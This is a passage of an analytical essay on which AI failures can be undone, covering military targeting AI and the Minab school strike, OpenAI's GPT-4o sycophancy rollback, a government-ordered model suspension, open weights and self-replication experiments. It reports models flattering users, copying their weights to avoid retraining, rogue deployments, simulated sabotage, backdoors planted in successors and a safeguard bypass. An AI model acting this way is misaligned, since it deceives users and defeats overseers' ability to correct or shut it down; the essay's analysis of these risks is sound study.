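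| Users of an assistant | Yes, but with little knowledge of its failure rates | They can sue the company | Fairly high |
| People who never chose the product | None | Only if they learn that a model was involved | Low |

Soldiers accept a risk of death, but they can't refuse to serve beside a Patriot battery whose software they distrust. Civilians in Gaza did not agree to any risk. Besides the state secrets privilege, Sullivan mentions limits on government liability as a barrier to lawsuits. Kreps adds that without reliable records of which data and which version of a model produced a recommendation, commanders can't explain a strike to themselves, let alone to a court. She advises attaching that information to every recommendation.

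Users of ChatGPT have more choice and more ways to complain. By October 2026, they or their families had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to children, according to Qazinform's *ChatGPT tops 1 billion monthly users in record time*. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the plaintiff has to show that the chatbot caused it. Only about one in twelve weekly users pays, so most can't pressure the company by cancelling a subscription.

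Outsiders can also test a public product and publish the results for its users to judge, whereas people in Gaza had no way to test Lavender. The non-profit Common Sense Media opened more than a dozen accounts on ChatGPT for Teens and found that it often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports OpenAI's reply that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media disputes this for some of its accounts.

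The people in the table's last row are easy to overlook because companies don't count them as users. They include anyone killed by a user after long conversations with a chatbot, if the chatbot contributed, the Hugging Face staff who had to deal with an attack by another company's agents, and job applicants. An applicant rejected by 20 firms loses much less than a family living next to a man marked as a target, but neither agreed to the system's use, and both may never learn that software played a part in the decision.

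## Which failures can be undone

A family that wins a lawsuit over a death gets money, but the person is still dead. One could conclude that military failures are the permanent ones, because they kill, whereas a company can always take a chatbot down. One could equally conclude the opposite, because a missile battery has an off switch and published software doesn't. Each conclusion relies on one meaning of "undoing" a failure, and there are at least four:

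- *Undoing the harm* means returning the people affected to something like their earlier position.
- *Withdrawing the system* means stopping it from doing any more.
- *Correcting the cause* means finding the fault and removing it from every copy in use.
- *Recovering the earlier choice* means being able to decide again, on roughly the old terms, whether to have the system at all.

Withdrawing a system doesn't necessarily restore the option of working without it. An army can switch off a program that finds launchers in photographs whenever it likes, but if it dismissed its photo analysts three years ago, it must train new ones before it can do the work without the program.

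| Failure | Undo the harm | Withdraw the system | Correct the cause | Recover the earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken shootdown | No | At once, but its protection goes too | Usually, once somebody finds it | Mostly |
| Strike that starts an escalation | No | At once, but the fighting goes on | In the software, yes | Only if the opponent cooperates |
| Faulty chatbot update | Partly, and nobody knows how far | Within days | Yes | Yes for the update, less so for chatbots |
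| Released model weights | Depends on what people do with them | No | Only in new versions | No |
| Model that copies itself | Depends on what the copies do | Only by stopping every copy | Not in copies already running | Probably not |

### A shootdown and an escalation

The deaths of the aircrew whom Patriot killed in 2003 cannot be undone, but the Army could switch off the Patriot batteries and change their software and procedures. Switching them off leaves a base under missile attack without their protection, so an army can easily withdraw a faulty weapon only if it has something else to use or can do without one for a while.

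Suppose that a coastal battery's software wrongly classifies a neighbouring country's patrol boat as an attacker, and the battery sinks it with 12 sailors aboard. The operators switch the software off within a minute, and engineers correct it within a week. By then the neighbour may have shelled the battery, and the first country may have shelled back. The fighting can continue without the faulty software, so most of the deaths could come after the army has switched it off and corrected it.

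The government can still apologise, offer compensation and explain the mistake, but restoring the earlier peace now depends on an opponent who may not believe the explanation. Kreps's advice to record which data and model version produced each recommendation would help, because the government could show the opponent that record. It would help less with a trained network than with rules like Patriot's, because a foreign admiral can check the explanation that a program defined an attacking boat too broadly, but not the explanation that a network gave his boat a score of 0.97.

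### The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update a few days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

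OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. The mistake resembles the one with the robot arm, whose trainers also rewarded what looked good to a person watching.

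Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of the company's deployment tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

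OpenAI had trained the model to earn approval, and it judges trials like this one partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which also measure approval. The trial could therefore hardly have settled the matter, and the testers' unease was more independent evidence.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid introducing new problems, and it was complete about five days after the rollout began.

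In three of the four senses, this was a fairly good recovery. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, still had the old version to restore, and promised to test for sycophancy and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. But a rollback does not reverse the harm from decisions users have already made, such as resigning from a job. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If the update led one in 100,000 of them to make a bad decision they would otherwise have avoided, that would be 5,000 people. This rate is invented, and the real one could be much lower or higher.

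OpenAI also wrote that it had learned how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, more than it had noticed even a year before. It could restore the previous GPT-4o for these users in a day, but getting them to go back to asking other people would have been harder, and some of them may not have had anyone else to ask.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI withdrew its update by choice, but in June 2026 the US government forced a withdrawal by applying export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

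According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the models' release. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order.

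The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic disagreed with the order and had an obvious interest in making the finding look minor, so its account of how serious the problem was deserves some caution. Its explanation of what prompted the order is specific, though, and names the company that found the bypass.

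The suspension was not a response to any known harm from the model, but it is still a useful test of withdrawal. It showed that an operator can remove a hosted model from use worldwide in an evening, on a government's instruction and against its own judgement. The error message that Willison's script received recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover, so users had a fallback. After only three days, few people can have reorganised their work around Fable 5. Suspending a model that hospitals and banks had used for three years would be a harder test.

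The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

If Anthropic is right that the order was a mistake, the mistake was reversible. That supports giving governments such a power, since they can use it on weak evidence and correct a mistake within weeks. But the power also gives customers a reason to worry, because a company in Berlin that depends on a hosted American model can lose access in an evening through no fault of its own. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation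 in the use of export controls against foreign users of AI.

### Released weights

That company would be safer with an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters (weights) the developer has published for anyone to download. Nobody else can switch off a copy that someone runs on their own servers, which protects the company but also protects a criminal using the same model.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, explains why the usual repairs don't work. Basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Whoever runs the model can also disable additional safeguards, such as the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5. If researchers discover a new way round the safeguards, the developer can publish a better version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. AISI mentions early evidence that leaving certain data out of training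 can stop a model from learning harmful skills, but it is still unclear how well this works in practice.

A developer that publishes weights deliberately gives up the power to withdraw them, usually in exchange for benefits such as independent research and customers who can't be cut off. The permanent loss may also be smaller than it seems. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given capability has historically fallen fast, so a dangerous capability would probably spread eventually even if the first developer to reach it kept its weights secret. AISI calls the time defenders would have to prepare before then an "adaptation buffer". On this view, the permanent loss is preparation time. If a capability would otherwise have stayed with a few careful companies for two years, defenders lose up to two years. That loss could be minor if the model only writes slightly better emails,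 but disastrous if it helps to make a weapon.

The weights of narrow military systems can leak too. If a drone crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy may recover its classifier and calculate adversarial examples against the real parameters instead of a substitute model's. The army can't get the weights back, but it can retrain the classifier in its other drones, which makes the captured copy less useful to the enemy. The developer of an open-weight model has no such remedy, because it can't change the copies it is worried about.

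### A model that copies itself

People have to download open weights, but a model skilled enough at hacking could in principle copy its own weights to other people's computers, where its operator could neither correct it nor switch it off. CNAS calls this self-exfiltration and counts it as one of two kinds of misalignment failure that may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into getting money and computing power, extracting the model's weights, running them elsewhere and staying there. The models tested could rent computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but had trouble with identity checks. AISI reports that on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and that by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. The tasks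 are simplified, and models were still weakest at the later steps.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, joined the steps together. The researchers, from the safety group Palisade Research, told an agent to break into a server through a vulnerable web application, find login details, copy over a model and the software that runs it, and start the copy. These are the shares of runs that ended with a working copy, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

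| Model | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The two Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models' weights sit on their developers' servers, out of the agent's reach, so the researchers gave those models Qwen3.5-122B to copy instead. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next computer through a different weakness, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

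This is good evidence that current models have the basic skills, but not that a model could spread across the internet. Each target had one easy weakness and no defences, stored its login details where real applications rarely do, and had the expensive graphics processors that the models need. The prompt also told the agent which server to attack. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in the study, as saying that the test environments were "like soft jelly". He adds that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable.

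Copies multiply only if each produces more than one other, on average, before somebody shuts it down. At a success rate of 33 per cent, each copy must attack more than three suitable computers. At 6 per cent, which was Qwen3.5-122B's rate at the third link in a chain, it must attack about 17. Air and colleagues think finding such computers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Detection would probably slow such a model less than a shortage of targets would, because each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a security report the researchers cite.

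This shortage may not last. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe experiments at Anthropic with small models on cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match that by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

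Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) points out that the tests left out some security steps, so "months away" is best read as an estimate of skill under favourable conditions. The copies would also spread slowly, doubling every few days. If they doubled every three days and nobody stopped them, one copy would become about ten in 10 days and about a million in 60. Defenders would have some time to act, but they could not switch off the copies from one central point.

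Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and O'Reilly observes that malware has been copying itself for decades. Defenders fight an ordinary worm partly by closing the weakness it uses, which stops every copy from spreading that way. Zhou and Freeman's copies could work out unfamiliar devices by themselves, so they might just switch to another weakness when one is closed. This matters for the third sense of reversibility, because defenders would be correcting a cause that changes.

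All these experiments measure what models can do when told to. The evidence on whether they would replicate unprompted is more reassuring. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to do so spontaneously. Models have tried to replicate in experiments designed to provoke it. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that provocation the rate was 0.5 per cent. Someone with a grudge or a criminal business could also instruct an open-weight model to spread, which requires no misalignment.

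METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the broadest assessment of what models might do inside the companies that build them. It is based on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months. The companies could redact information or leave the exercise without explanation, though METR says the report marks any redactions important to its conclusions.

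Two leading companies have nevertheless made replication less prominent in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, but the 2026 version dropped that requirement. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer delays a release. These decisions were easier to defend when the best models failed nearly every time they tried to replicate.

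### A model that helps to train its successors

The other case that CNAS considers hard to reverse is a misaligned model passing its fault to its successors, which it could do without escaping. Companies increasingly use models to generate training data, write training code, shape reward signals and evaluate new models. A misaligned model in these roles might write examples that reinforce its own tendencies, plant a backdoor, or overlook a problem when it evaluates the next model. That model might then do the same for its own successor. Patriot's faults could also survive a software update if nobody noticed them, but Patriot did not write its own updates.

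A model might not need much influence over the data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 poisoned documents, although the backdoor was simple and the models were small. Checking each generation several times would be little better than checking it once if every check relied on the same model, because the checks would all share the same blind spot.

CNAS presents this as a possibility without giving an example, and there are reasons to doubt that it is close. If Hägele and colleagues are right that models' errors on long tasks mostly scatter, much of a model's bad influence on training data would scatter too, rather than push its successor in one direction. CNAS also reports that later models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved less than o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the opposite of what one would expect if faults were building up across generations. That improvement is weak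 evidence against hidden faults, since a model that concealed its misalignment would also appear to have improved.

The damage would not have to be permanent, either. A developer that keeps its old models and training data can return to the last sound generation and train again from there, much as OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o. It would lose the progress made since, perhaps a year or two, which is a serious but bearable loss in a race. But it would be hard to tell which generation was the last sound one. CNAS warns that alignment is hard to verify even with full access to a trained model, so the developer might go back two generations when the fault had entered four generations ago.

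### What it is worth to be able to turn back

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why an irreversible decision needs a stronger case than a reversible one. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness. People who wait a year can still build, and by then they may know more about what the land is worth. That knowledge would come too late if they had already built. Keeping the choice open therefore has its own value, usually called option value, which a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

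Suppose that a sound AI system brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw, in which case it costs 100 per period instead. The expected result of using it for one period is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

If the operator knows before the second period whether the system is flawed, and can withdraw it if so, the second period is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

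| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, able to withdraw | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| Deploy, unable to withdraw | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait, and learn without deploying | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last total is 0 because an operator who has learned nothing still expects to lose 1 by deploying, and so never deploys. Being able to withdraw is worth 10, the difference between 8 and −2.

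Option value can also justify waiting when the average result is good. If the chance of a flaw is only 5 per cent, deploying irreversibly yields 4.5 per period, or 9 in total, while waiting and learning yields 9.5. An operator who looked only at the averages would deploy and end up slightly worse off.

People can accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether to deploy. A developer who believes that only real use reveals flaws compares 8 with 0 and sees waiting as a waste. A critic who believes that more testing would reveal them compares 8 with 9 and would rather wait. Another critic, who doubts that anyone could withdraw the system, compares −2 with 0 or 9 and would refuse to deploy it. They can disagree about whether testing would reveal the flaws and whether the system could be withdrawn even if they value progress and fear risk equally.

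Learning is also a matter of degree. Let *q* be the chance that the first period of use reveals a flaw if there is one, and *w* the chance that testing reveals it while the operator waits. As long as these chances are high enough to make the second period worthwhile, the totals are

- 10*q* − 2 for deploying with the power to withdraw;
- 10*w* − 1 for waiting.

Deploying is the best choice only if *q* exceeds *w* by more than 0.1 and is itself above 0.2. For a launcher detector in peacetime, *w* can be high because testers can collect photographs from new angles, so the army should usually wait. For a frontier model that recognises its tests, *w* may be low, which strengthens the case for deploying it to learn from use. But *q* may be low too. Sycophancy was visible to ordinary users within days, but secret sabotage of the kind that Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out in a simulation might stay hidden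 for the whole first period. If neither testing nor use is likely to reveal a flaw, being able to withdraw the system is of little use, because nobody would know when to do it.

The example also assumes that a flaw does no more harm in the first period than in the second. If the harm in the first period were 1,000, deploying with the power to withdraw would yield −82, and most of the loss would happen before anybody could react. An operator can reduce the early loss by starting with fewer users. In the original example, starting with 1 per cent of users cuts the expected loss in the first period from 1 to 0.01 and raises the total to 8.99, nearly as good as a perfect test, provided that 1 per cent of users are enough to reveal the flaw. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update shows that this condition can fail even when the flaw is visible. A small trial protects much less against a model that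 can copy itself, because one escaped copy may be enough to cause the harm.

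## Frontier models inside military operations

In 2026 the US armed forces used a frontier model to help choose bombing targets, and they offered others to all their staff. One system can now be both brittle and unverifiable. These comparisons are between military perception systems and civilian frontier models, so they may seem out of date. Whether they are still useful depends on what each kind of software did.

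### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the defence journal War on the Rocks, US Central Command, the headquarters running the American campaign, used Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its staff accessed the model through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

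Maven started in 2017 as a narrow perception project. GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes software that detects and identifies objects in images and video to show analysts where to look. Palantir's platform does much more. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets and recommends weapons. The article also reports that Claude ranks the targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. It therefore seems that the narrow detectors process the images, while the frontier model ranks targets and drafts text.

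Accounts of Claude's part conflict. In the New York Times article *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (March 2026), Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues write that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Military Times credits the software with hundreds of strike coordinates on a day when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Some journalists may be crediting Claude with the output of the whole platform. The difference between a point of interest and a target matters because an officer has to adopt the first before it becomes the second, and nobody has said publicly how much work the officer does before adopting it.

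The pace is also hard to interpret. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each, and planners had started choosing targets before the war. According to War on the Rocks, intelligence officials have publicly committed to a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. At that rate, the same 50 teams would have three minutes per target.

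In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the latest with public results, Maven identified 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The detectors may have improved a great deal since. No comparable figure for Claude's rankings seems to be public, and it isn't obvious what such a figure would measure, since two competent officers could rank the same targets differently.

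### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN-backed mission counted more than 150 dead. Iranian state media, cited by KEYT, reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Barnes and colleagues found that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that it later had public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target, and Central Command officers used that data to create the coordinates. Investigators considered whether AI was to blame, but officials told the newspaper in March that this was unlikely and that the cause was probably human error.

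Bloomberg later published a fuller account from officials involved in the inquiry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's report that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The order for an overwhelming opening assault had also left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

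The two accounts are compatible. The outdated record predated the use of AI, and reliance on AI may have removed a check that would have caught it. According to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, the school was in Maven under its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. Claude may therefore have ranked it, but no public account establishes that it did, or that officers with slower tools would have noticed the mistake. Such mistakes also happen without language models. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of outdated maps, killing three people.

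The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported that the government had still not formally released them. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack.

On this evidence, Minab is a poor example of either brittleness or misalignment. No account describes a detector misreading a photograph or a model pursuing an objective of its own. The closest parallel is with the Israeli data on Patriot's clock, because in both cases somebody had noticed the problem, but the information did not reach the people who needed it in time. AI added a false expectation that software would detect the problem. After the attack, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, Palantir built tools to re-examine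 intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A frontier model might do this better than a narrow detector, because software trained to find vehicles won't report a playground in a naval base, while a general model that can read images might if somebody asks it to look.

### GenAI.mil and the 30-day rule

Targeting accounts for a small part of the Pentagon's use of frontier models. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. The January 2026 strategy, which based its reasoning about risk on a race with rivals, aimed to give three million civilian and military personnel access to such models.

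ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* quotes a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, as saying that the number of people using frontier models rose from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million in June. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* gives 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts over five months. If the total was 30 million, the average user sent about 23 prompts, or roughly one a week. Much of the work is clerical. Michael's example, which Fortune (2026) also reports, is a mandatory report to Congress that once took 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. A false sentence in such a report would be embarrassing but is unlikely to cause deaths.

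The strategy also requires the Pentagon to field new frontier models within 30 days of their release, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated this requirement. War on the Rocks contrasts the deadline with the Pentagon's capacity to check the models. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. In May 2025 the Secretary cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. According to Legis1, GAO similarly concluded in June 2026 that having fewer staff reduced the capacity to oversee tests.

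If a company releases a new model every three months and a thorough independent evaluation takes a year, four newer models will be out by the time the evaluation ends. The Pentagon could keep using the model it had tested, as it would with a missile, but the 30-day rule discourages this.

The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading AI projects, so an order to move quickly doesn't prove that anyone did. War on the Rocks argues for faster adoption but warns that rushed testing will defeat the purpose, because operators bypass tools they have learned not to trust. It may be too hopeful to expect operators to learn that distrust in time. At Minab, some staff reportedly trusted a tool too much, and users of a fluent model have few chances to learn distrust before a serious failure.

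### The Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. CNN reported this on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). The Pentagon has not commented, so the details may change.

In Hindustan Times' account, *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Commanders treated it as accurate. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military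 to Board a Chinese Ship*, military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, realised that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and stopped the operation.

It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, though a former official told CNN that the government's tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Nobody has named the model, so it may not have been a leading one, and The Maritime Executive notes that older chatbots make things up more often. The public doesn't know what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing to board, according to TechRadar.

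The failure required no attacker or hidden objective, and neither did that of the Air Force program, which reported 90 per cent confidence but was usually wrong. That program's users could learn to distrust its score, but the analyst's second use of AI made an invented finding look the same as a verified one. Officers reasonably take a properly formatted report as a sign that a trained person has weighed the evidence, but a chatbot can now produce such a report when nobody has.

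Justin Lynch, a defence specialist quoted in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, says the chatbot was not designed for targeting and probably shouldn't have been used this way. He is right, but the same mistake could hardly have happened with a narrow system. A launcher detector can't answer a question about a ship's manifest, so no analyst can misuse it that way. A general model, whose appeal is mostly its versatility, will usually attempt any task it is given.

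People caught the error in time. They probably had longer than the minute that the Patriot crew had in 2003, since cargo ships are slow. But one success doesn't show how often such checks succeed, and CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching them.

### GAO's review of ten projects

GAO's October 2026 review gives some idea of how the Pentagon checks its own AI projects. GAO surveyed officials about 10 of the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had reported by February, among them automatic target recognition and AI agents. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the less comfortable answers:

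- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks with using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The six are not obviously bad news, because a team that looks for risks and finds some may be better prepared than one that finds none. The three are more troubling, because monitoring in real use is the main fallback when testing can't establish how a model will behave. But some of the projects were at an early stage, when people may not yet have decided who would do the monitoring.

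These numbers can't support claims about all 378 uses, because GAO didn't choose the ten projects at random and officials reported the answers themselves. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. The ten also mix narrow and general systems, so the survey doesn't show which kind has more problems. The tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction, so a project can depart from them without breaking a rule.

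Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon division responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, but had done neither by 22 October.

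### Whether existing weapons rules are enough

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, argues that AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems are a new category and need their own rules. A system belongs to this category if it depends on machine learning in a way that brings specific risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places, and if it contributes with some autonomy to decisions or advice about lethal force. It can qualify even if a person oversees it.

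These criteria sort the systems discussed so far as follows:

| System | Depends on machine learning | Contributes to decisions on lethal force | In the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in 2003 | No | Yes | No |
| Maven's object detectors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude inside Maven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The chatbot in the ship case | Yes | Indirectly | Arguable |
| GenAI.mil drafting a report to Congress | Yes | No | No |

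The new category therefore separates trained systems from programmed ones and isn't limited to weapons built on frontier models. It groups a simple object detector with Claude. This distinction is sensible if the worry is that nobody can read how a system reaches its answers, but it is less helpful for problems that only frontier models have, such as recognising when they are being tested.

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US military, takes the opposite view in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. On this view, the Pentagon's existing rule, Directive 3000.09, is the right standard. It demands rigorous verification, realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the Pentagon lacks a framework for testing each model for each use, with statistical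 scores, instead of approving it for general use. General models could organise the work, and specialised, tested tools could carry it out.

This proposal addresses one of the hardest problems in testing frontier models, which is that nobody knows what tasks they will be given. If the Pentagon approves a model only for matching site names across two databases, testers can write an answer key and count the errors. The NeurIPS paper also calls for tests specific to each task, so the two sides differ mainly on whether the existing directive is precise enough to make such tests happen. According to the paper, the directive calls for review after model updates but doesn't define which updates are "substantial" enough to need it. That gap matters more for frontier models than for missiles because new models are due every few months.

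Testing each use has two practical weaknesses. The Pentagon has lost many of the people who would do the testing, and staff can use an approved chatbot for purposes nobody approved. The analyst in the ship case only had to type a question. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that answers questions about cargo, even though aircraft took off because of the chatbot's answer.

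### Who judges whether a model is reliable enough

Even with good tests, someone has to decide what result is good enough, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should decide. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic insisted on keeping the power to limit the use of its models in fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon rejected this and declared the company a supply chain risk. In May, it raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorised on its most classified networks from one to eight. The June memorandum ordered the government to end contracts with companies that restrict its use of their models.

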